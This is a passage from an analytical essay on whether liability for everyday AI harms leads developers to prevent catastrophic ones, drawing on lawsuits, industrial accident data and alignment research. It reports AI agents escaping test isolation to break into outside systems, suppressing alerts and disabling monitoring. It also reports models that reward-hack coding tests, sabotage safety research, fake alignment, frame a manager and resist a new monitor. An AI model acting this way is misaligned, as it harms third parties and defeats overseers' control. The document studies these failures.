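A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A developer could prevent some such injuries by making the model more accurate, but telling users to see a doctor costs much less.

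In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The warning presumably made some readers more sceptical, but it did not make ChatGPT less likely to produce the false statement.

Improving accuracy would be a more expensive response to both kinds of claim than adding a warning. As with the medical chatbot discussed earlier, a developer might do this by using a more capable model, which could raise catastrophic risk. For these harms, a developer that only adds a warning may therefore do less damage than one that tries to improve accuracy.

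### Paying less without preventing harm

The *Walters* ruling shows that a developer can reduce its damages without reducing the harm. The cheapest measures, as defined so far, remove the most compensable harm per dollar. But a company that cares only about money wants to remove the most *liability* per dollar, and its lawyers may be able to do that more cheaply than its engineers.

Disclaimers and terms of use are the simplest examples of measures that can reduce a company's liability without reducing harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI pointed out that the boy was under 18, had used ChatGPT without his parents' consent and had broken its terms of service. If a court accepts this defence, the company owes less for the same death. A rule in the terms prevents harm only if users follow it or the company enforces it, for example by checking ages.

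An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one customer at a time. If a faulty product costs 1,000 customers $500 each, a successful class action could recover the full $500,000. If only 20 customers go to arbitration and all of them win, the company pays $10,000 plus fees. Its damages are 98% lower, even though the product caused the same $500,000 in losses.

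An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay legal claims against another. A hospital might agree to cover any claim against the developer of the AI model it uses. The developer then has less reason to make the model safe, but the hospital has more reason to check it, and a well-informed hospital would pay less for a dangerous model. Several AI developers instead promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, which gives the developers more reason to avoid infringement.

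Like the filter, these legal measures can displace a useful precaution. In the invented example, alignment training cost $30 million a year and halved expected damages of $100 million. If better contracts cut those damages to $40 million, the training would save only $20 million, so the developer would not buy it, though a $5 million filter would still pay for itself.

A company can also have its lawyers run the investigation after an incident. In the United States, legal privilege keeps confidential much of what a company and its lawyers tell each other to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Lawyers often direct investigations of ordinary data breaches for this reason, sometimes at the urging of cyber insurers. The company can still fix any fault it finds, but other developers may keep making the same mistake, and regulators may not realise how common it is. Secrecy can therefore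 save the company money while making a catastrophe more likely.

California accuses OpenAI of withholding this kind of information, though privilege may not be the reason. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng that draws on NBC News. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish detailed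 reports on its best-known incident and little about dozens of others.

Contracts bind only the people who agreed to them, so they help a developer defend itself against claims from its own users but not from strangers. Most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, as were the organisations whose computers the agents entered.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to break into computers and had meant to keep them isolated. The agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California complaint.

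OpenAI's agents had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* notes that one of these sites held health information. It also reports an intrusion at Ruby Gems, which distributes software packages, and attempted intrusions at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. California alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

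In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

All of this was compensable harm of the kind Weil's argument relies on, since the victims knew whom to sue.

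Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The records may be more useful to the public than the computing power, which would mostly help Hugging Face, because outside researchers could use them to look for the causes of the agents' behaviour.

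The lawsuits came from other parties. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit organisation, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the autonomous hack of Hugging Face. It asked a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes to OpenAI's development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. That injury is small and indirect compared with Hugging Face's.

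Florida's attorney general then asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party had approved. California sued on 16 November, arguing that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court had ruled on California's claims by the time of IBTimes UK's report.

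California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count far more violations, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company operates.

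Under such an injunction, a company would have to take the precautions the judge specifies, whereas a company that expects to pay damages can choose the cheapest ones. The judge could require containment even if it would cost the company more than it saved in damages. However, the judge would have to know which precautions work, and Weil likes damages partly because they leave the choice of precautions to the developer.

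### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the intrusions

OpenAI says it further isolated its test environments, restricted their network access and increased monitoring. It also created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

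Both companies also slowed some of their work. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

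These changes do much more to reduce catastrophic risk than a suicide filter does. An agent that cannot leave its test environment cannot break into Hugging Face, and it also cannot copy itself elsewhere or attack a power grid. In the invented example, containment prevented only 2% of compensable harm, so the developer had almost no reason to buy it. That figure made sense for a company whose victims were chatbot users, but containment may well be the cheapest way to prevent the next claim against a company whose agents break into other people's computers.

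Closing every route the agents used may still leave the cause in place, which is their willingness to attack outsiders. OpenAI would then be relying on its engineers to find the next route before the agents do. Monitoring has a similar weakness. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

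These precautions may have come so late because experimental models have almost no users who could sue. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training, which is roughly what one would expect if safety spending followed lawsuits. A more innocent explanation is that a company cannot measure what a model can do if a safeguard makes it refuse. But testing without safeguards would be a reason to contain the tests more tightly, and California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks.

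### Why the companies acted

The copyright case offers the clearest evidence that a lawsuit changed what a company did. Anthropic signed a settlement that requires it to destroy the pirated files.

OpenAI's response to the Raine suit is harder to interpret. It published its plans the same day, so the suit probably influenced the timing, but engineers may have started on the safeguards earlier. The company also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators, which gave it further reasons to add the same safeguards. Within a month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the case. Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

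An actual lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the changes that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and announced the training pause on 18 August, six weeks before LASST sued and three months before California did. Anthropic took similar steps, although none of the three suits over the intrusions named it.

Fear of future lawsuits could still have mattered. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter combined the threat of litigation with pressure from regulators, so the two are difficult to separate. By the end of September, California had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing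 Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The companies also had reasons of their own. Agents that can take over OpenAI's critical systems endanger OpenAI, which would want to stop them even if no outsider could sue. Customers are unlikely to use agents that might break into a business partner's computers. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI cared deeply about safety and would act alone until the industry agreed on shared standards. Bonta, by contrast, blames a culture that puts growth first. Neither man is neutral, and the messages OpenAI's executives sent each other before the pause would be better evidence than either statement.

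Still, claims over chatbots produced many suits but mostly narrow precautions. The broader changes followed the intrusions, even though the main victim didn't sue and the companies acted before anyone else sued. This weakens the idea that ordinary damages will lead developers to take the precautions that matter most. It also suggests that a visible failure can prompt broader changes in other ways, at least for a while. Companies can easily reverse a pause of a few weeks, but they will probably keep a filter that prevents lawsuits.

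The table below lists the cheapest response to each kind of harm, judging by what companies did first or could do with tools they already have.

| Kind of harm | Cheapest response | Catastrophic pathway it touches, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Buy the books; block replies that copy protected text | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Filter conversations, show crisis lines, limit access by age | Almost none, unless the company extends its monitoring to other dangers |
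| Delusions | Limit long conversations | None; training the model to flatter less costs more but might reduce misalignment |
| Violence planned with a chatbot's help | Flag conversations and alert the police | Misuse, such as a terrorist attack |
| Defamation and wrong advice | Add warnings; refer users to professionals | None; a more capable model could increase the risk |
| Intrusions by agents | Isolate tests, restrict network access, monitor agents | Escape of a misaligned system, for as long as the containment holds |

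## Whether preventing small accidents prevented disasters in other industries

Lawsuits over AI go back only a few years, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Mines, refineries and airlines have recorded their accidents for decades, and safety specialists in those industries still disagree about whether preventing minor injuries also prevents disasters.

The idea that preventing small accidents prevents disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the single major injury at the top.

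The accident triangle combines two claims. The first is that the ratio of small accidents to large ones stays roughly the same, and the second is that both have the same causes. Only the second gives an employer a reason to expect that dealing with the causes of small accidents will also prevent disasters, because the ratio could hold even if the causes had nothing in common.

### Heinrich's missing evidence

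Manuele (2011) reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* that he could not find Heinrich's research records. In the first edition of his book, Heinrich stated that all 330 accidents had the same cause. He dropped that sentence from later editions, and by the third he was describing 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person. He never explained the changes. The fourth edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases. To fit his ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have to be accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept records of such accidents.

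The revised claim also makes little sense for dangerous work. In Manuele's example, a construction worker on the tenth floor backs into an unguarded opening and falls to his death. Heinrich's numbers imply that he had a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Many people also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted as a major injury any case that an employer reported to its insurer or to the state, and he noted that most of these were not deaths or even fractures. So even if his ratio were accurate, we could learn little from it about deaths and nothing about disasters.

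Better evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees in the United States without proof of fault. Employers pay for this insurance, so they have a financial reason to prevent both small and large injuries. Manuele cites industry figures showing that claim frequency fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. But between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell about one-fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

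If the expensive claims are a proxy for the large harm, the elasticity is about 0.2. This is a rough guide, because it describes a whole economy over a few years rather than the effect of any one precaution. Some employers may, for example, have discouraged staff from claiming for small injuries. Still, even before considering uninsurable harms, the link between small and large compensable harms looks weak.

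### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170, according to Izundu. Workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and caught fire.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP funded the panel, and former US Secretary of State James Baker led it. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from hazards such as slips and falls. Process safety means preventing leaks, excessive pressure and similar failures that can lead to fires and explosions.

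BP had made real progress on personal safety before the explosion, but the panel concluded that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". Personal injuries and process failures need different remedies, since a handrail that prevents falls on the stairs does not stop a tower from overflowing.

BP also had more relevant warnings. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel alleged that the company had ignored thinning pipes, let equipment tests run late and failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries. A small leak that never catches fire is also a minor event, but it involves the same hazard as the explosion. Texas City therefore shows that counting the wrong small events is dangerous, but it gives no reason to ignore small events in general.

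Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon rig when the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. Investigators later reported that the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work, and that visiting managers were on board that day partly to praise its safety record. BP's own report, which Manuele quotes, attributed the accident to a series of mechanical failures, human judgments and problems with design and teamwork, rather than to a single cause. Most of these problems would not have shown up in the rig's injury rate.

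Two disasters at one company cannot show how often good injury rates mislead, because panels don't investigate refineries that have few injuries and never explode. A badly run company may also manage every kind of safety badly. HPOG's *Occupational safety vs process safety*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, accepts that the two are sometimes linked, for example when workers are unaware of risks in general, but advises companies to consider major hazards separately.

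### What injures miners and what kills them

Mining data allow a more direct check of the claim about causes. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the main causes of accidents at US mines from 2000 to 2012, separately for each level of severity. The table below compares each cause's share of deaths with its share of minor injuries (those that needed more than first aid but caused no lost working days). The last column divides one share by the other. This ratio is the elasticity of a precaution that prevents the same proportion of minor injuries and deaths from that cause and has no effect on other causes.

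| Cause | Share of minor injuries | Share of deaths | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling materials | 34.6% | At most 1.3% | Under 0.04 |
| Hand tools | 21.2% | At most 1.3% | Under 0.07 |
| Machinery | 15.5% | 18.8% | 1.2 |
| Slips and falls | 11.6% | 9.8% | 0.8 |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 5.7% | 28.9% | 5.1 |
| Roof falls | 3.5% | 8.8% | 2.5 |

A mine that eliminated every accident with materials and hand tools would have less than half as many minor injuries but almost as many deaths. An employer that wants to cut its injury count might well start with those accidents if gloves and lifting lessons cost less than new trucks. It would learn very little about the effect of that choice from the average link between small and large accidents.

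Other research also finds differences between fatal and non-fatal accidents. In *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992) examined 99 serious accidents on site, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the rest in type and contributing factors, though 20 fatal accidents is a small sample. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) cite two sets of construction statistics in which fatal and non-fatal accidents have different distributions.

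Some employers now study deaths separately from minor accidents. ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* describes a task force, set up by the consultancy ORC, whose members reported more than 70 fatal and near-fatal cases so that it could look for their root causes. But someone would have to examine minor accidents in the same way to find out whether their causes are different.

The evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, cite an earlier study of British railways that found that minor and severe events had consistent causes. Their own results also give the triangle some support.

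### Mines with more small accidents

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. They found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

Mines that went on to have a death had reported 3.62 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees), compared with 1.70 at other mines. The relative gap was much wider for near misses, at 1.21 compared with 0.18.

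Yorio and Moore then estimated that each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.63, and each additional near miss by 1.08. Some of this reflects size, because a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. After they accounted for hours worked and the other types of accident, the figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02. Minor injuries and lost-time injuries no longer had a statistically significant effect.

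These results do not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 near misses raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury does. However, the effects multiply, so the correct figure from their numbers is about 25, or about 16 after the adjustments. Yorio and Moore also reject a fixed ratio. They expect fewer small accidents to mean fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion.

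Even that may be too confident, because the researchers did not test whether the accidents had common causes. About three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or face. Roof falls happen in underground mines, but nearly half the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, which companies mostly dig at the surface. The statistical model did not account for the type of mine, so a near miss may partly just indicate that a mine is underground. To that extent, preventing a few roof falls would not remove the other dangers of mining underground.

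Another, more encouraging explanation is that a roof fall that hits nobody could easily have killed someone, as Yorio and Moore point out, so it makes sense that such falls would predict deaths better than cut hands do.

Neither mining study provides much evidence about disasters, because both treated a year with one death and a year with many as the same outcome. The explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010 killed 29 people but counted once. Most of the other fatal events killed one person, which is a compensable loss.

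### Airlines with more incidents did not have more deaths

If minor incidents predicted disasters well, airlines that reported more of them should also have had more passenger deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They measured the chance that a passenger would die on a randomly chosen flight, weighting each fatal crash by the share of passengers killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2.

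They compared this risk with each major US airline's rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents between January 1990 and March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, where 1 would mean that the two rates rose together perfectly and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Airlines with more reported non-fatal events therefore tended to have slightly lower death rates, and the relationship was more negative for more serious events. In earlier slides with the same figures, Barnett (1997) observed that removing minor events from the count made it a worse measure of passenger risk.

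The data are too sparse to show that accidents protect passengers. The United States had only about ten major airlines at the time, so a correlation weaker than about 0.6 in either direction could easily be chance. Fatal accidents were also very rare, with only 15 in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996 on the airlines with long-established national networks. USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of death of passengers on the others, but Barnett and Wang calculate an 11% probability that the unluckiest airline would have done that badly even if all had been equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about one-fifth of the others'.

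The change over time is harder to explain as chance. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on major US domestic airlines, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. Better reporting could account for some of the increase, since an airline that encourages pilots to report problems will seem to have more of them. A regulator that rewarded airlines for low incident counts might get fewer reports without making anyone safer.

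A narrower comparison looks more useful. A later analysis published by the Institute for Systems Research considers runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. From 1994 to 2007, US airports had 199 incursions in the most serious category, 297 in the second and 1,152 in the third. Three incursions were fatal. The analysis addresses how much of the risk of a deadly collision to assign to each category. This is sensible because any of these incursions could have ended in a collision, unlike an accident in which a passenger burns a hand on hot coffee.

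### The same hazard and the same barriers

Small events seem to predict large ones when both come from the same hazard and the same barriers guard against both. A barrier is anything that keeps a hazard from doing harm, such as a guard rail, a relief valve or an alarm that someone responds to.

The safety researcher Linda Bellamy helped build a Dutch database that makes such comparisons possible. *Investigated serious occupational accidents in the Netherlands, 1998-2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) describes 20,030 investigations by the Dutch Labour Inspectorate. The project team classified them by the barriers that failed and the management failures behind them. Bellamy (2018) reports that the database then held more than 30,000 occupational accidents and 330 releases of dangerous substances at major-hazard sites.

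Bellamy concluded in 2015 that ordinary accidents can help companies understand major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. A small chemical leak may reveal the corrosion or poor maintenance that could later cause a large one, but a fall from a ladder at the same plant probably won't. Bellamy's database covers accidents serious enough for an inspector to investigate, so it is less informative about trivial injuries. Manuele rejects the triangle but similarly accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a lot of energy, as with electrical contacts or heavy vehicles.

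The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each reactor malfunction came to damaging the core. Suppose a cooling pump fails and two backups remain, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if both depend on the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. The programme gives more weight to an event when fewer safeguards remain, even if nobody gets hurt.

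In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the problem in time. In 1979, much the same sequence, with the same type of valve and the same misunderstanding, led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Dealing with either the valve or the misunderstanding after the first event might have prevented the second.

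However, a company can respond to an excellent warning with a useless precaution, as the company in Weil's clinical trial would if it hired the nurse. If loose rock from a mine roof keeps injuring workers, better helmets will protect them from small stones but not from a collapse. Bolting the roof prevents both, because it strengthens the barrier that a disaster would have to break.

Heinrich told employers to look for "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause" of an accident and deal with that. This advice would often lead them to provide helmets. A developer that buys the cheapest measure first follows much the same rule.

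In a case Manuele describes, an auditor advised a company to replace a worn-out alarm for a highly toxic gas. Managers kept the old alarm, cut the maintenance staff by a third and told employees to test the air before they entered the area. The new procedure cost almost nothing, but supervisors let people skip it. The detector and the alarm eventually failed, and the gas killed an employee who had not tested the air.

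### How a limit on losses can make the worst losses larger

The accident data suggest that precautions against small harms may do little about large ones. In finance, a rule meant to control losses can make the worst losses bigger.

Banks and investment funds often limit their value at risk, which is the loss they expect not to exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) modeled a cautious investor under such a limit and found that the investor may choose investments that lose more in the worst outcomes than those it would choose without the limit.

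An example with invented numbers shows why. A fund manager has $100 million to invest for a year that may be good, bad or a crash. The manager can buy claims that each pay out in only one of these outcomes. A claim that pays $1 in a crash costs four cents, although a crash has only a 1% chance, because everyone wants money when markets collapse. The manager divides the budget in proportion to the chance of each outcome, which is the best choice under one standard assumption about attitudes to risk (logarithmic utility).

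| Outcome | Chance | Price of $1 in that outcome | Final wealth without the limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 80% | $0.56 | $143m | $114m |
| Bad year | 19% | $0.40 | $47.5m | $88m |
| Crash | 1% | $0.04 | $25m | $20m |

Without a limit, the manager spends $80 million on claims for a good year, $19 million on claims for a bad year and $1 million on claims for a crash. If the fund's owners allow no more than a 1% chance of losing over $12 million, the manager must end a bad year with at least $88 million, and the claims for that outcome cost $35.2 million. That leaves $64.8 million for the other two outcomes. The manager still divides this 80 to 1, so spending on claims for a crash falls from $1 million to $0.8 million.

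The chance of losing over $12 million drops from 20% to 1%, and the owners may feel much safer. But the loss in a crash grows from $75 million to $80 million. Expected losses from bad years fall by 77% and those from crashes rise by 7%, so the limit's elasticity is about −0.09.

The limit restricts how often large losses happen but not how large they are, so even a careful, honest manager can remain exposed to crash losses without breaching it, as long as crashes remain rare enough. In Basak and Shapiro's full model, which has many possible outcomes, the manager chooses to leave the very worst unprotected because protection against them costs the most relative to their probability. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead, so that a larger loss uses up more of the limit.

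A judgment-proof developer faces a similar gap, but the comparison is limited because Basak and Shapiro's manager has a fixed sum to invest, whereas a developer can raise more money for safety. The result would apply better to something the developer can't easily buy more of, such as the time of its most experienced safety researchers.

### How far AI resembles these cases

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents look more like runway incursions than like workers slipping at a refinery, because the barriers the agents got past would also have to contain a more dangerous system. Chatbot injuries have less in common with an AI system escaping its controls. A self-harm filter is closer to a miner's helmet, which reduces injuries, than to the roof bolts that help keep a mine from collapsing.

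Small and large accidents are more likely to share a cause in AI than in a refinery, because a developer may use the same model to talk to millions of people, write software and run its agents. A flaw from training can turn up in all of these settings. A model's tendency to deceive, for example, could affect both a customer and the company's own engineers, whereas a loose handrail does not weaken a storage tank. The developer also decides how many barriers its products share. If it relies on the model's general reluctance to help with harmful requests, the same barrier protects against suicide and bioterrorism, but if it builds a separate filter for each, improving one may do nothing for the other.

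Past accidents are also a less useful guide for AI than for mining. Mine managers can learn something about this year's risks from last year's record because the rock and the machines are mostly the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one couldn't. A model might also learn to hide its faults from an inspector.

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because plants have run similar pumps for years. No one has comparable figures for how often a monitor would miss a capable model that was trying to evade it. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards to estimate the chance that they all fail could also be badly misleading, because a model that learns to fool one monitor may be able to fool the others.

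## Whether correcting everyday AI failures corrects dangerous ones

A flaw in an AI model could lead to both a lawsuit and a disaster, but a developer can often prevent the lawsuit without fixing the flaw. Experiments therefore need to test whether minor and dangerous failures share a cause inside the model, and whether developers' usual remedies act on that cause.

Since 2025, researchers have found fairly good evidence that everyday and dangerous AI failures share causes in laboratory models. Their results on remedies are more mixed, and some remedies have made other failures worse.

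### How insecure code led to malicious answers

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models including OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

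*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the wider misbehaviour did not appear in the control experiments, which trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the models seem to have responded to the fact that the flaws would harm someone who had not asked for them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. In a related experiment cited in the paper, a model with only 14 billion parameters (the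 numbers that training adjusts) gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost entirely coherent.

People also sue over bad medical advice, so a developer that removed it from its training data to avoid lawsuits might prevent some wider misalignment too. Removing only some of it might be enough, because Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only once about a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were wrong.

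It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The bad advice in these experiments came from a model that the researchers had told to be wrong. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains, domination and similar themes. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the pages did.

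### The cause inside the model

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these features and found ten that had an especially large effect on the model's answers.

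The most powerful of the ten features was active mainly in passages spoken by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models they had fine-tuned on bad data. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in four openly available models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

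This is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation between two kinds of failure, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Rewarding it for one kind of harmful answer strengthens a character that would give such an answer, and that character also behaves badly in other ways.

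The misalignment also took little data to correct. Wang and colleagues gave the model they had trained on insecure code 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health. However, the model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code, so the health advice did more to correct the wider misalignment than the original fault.

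Suppose a customer sues because a model's insecure code let thieves into the customer's accounts. Retraining the model on secure code may also remove the toxic persona. But the developer could instead scan the code for security flaws before customers receive it. Scanning would protect the next customer without affecting the persona, and a developer that already had a scanner would probably use it first.

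Wang and colleagues warn that their result does not mean light retraining can fix every kind of misalignment. They also created the fault themselves shortly before repairing it. A tendency that developed over months of training might be harder to remove.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point, because it can develop without anyone choosing bad examples. Developers train coding models by rewarding them for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Some models learn to end the program before the tests run, or to write the expected answers into it, and still receive the reward. In everyday use, a customer then pays for software that passes its tests but doesn't work.

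In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying consequence. They told a model about some possible cheats, then trained it on coding tasks, drawn from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept the goals of its training.

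Ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style conversations, made this model behave well in chats, but the model remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acts by using software tools. A developer that checked only chats would have thought the problem was fixed. Most of the lawsuits described earlier concern chatbots, so they give developers the strongest reason to make this kind of partial fix.

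The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment with openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found that the models learned to cheat quite reliably but became more widely misaligned only sometimes. In one test, a model working for a trading firm learns that the firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager gets into trouble with the financial regulator, and it can frame someone. One version of Olmo-7B, a small model, did so in 65% of trials. The same model tried to stop a new monitoring system from going into use in only 4% of trials. After a second run of the same training, the rates were 39% for framing someone and 10% for trying to stop the monitoring system.

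These failures clearly do not rise and fall together. A developer also cannot assume that a polite model is safe. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and it gave no misaligned answers on their main set of questions but became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. Other researchers have taught models to cheat in many different ways and found almost no wider misalignment. So reward hacking can be a shared cause of small and serious failures, but the link varies a good deal with the model and its training.

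### Which remedies stopped the spread

Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared several remedies on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions usually failed and cheating succeeded. By the end, the model cheated almost every time. It also became more misaligned on a score that combined ten measures, such as deceiving users unprompted and framing a colleague.

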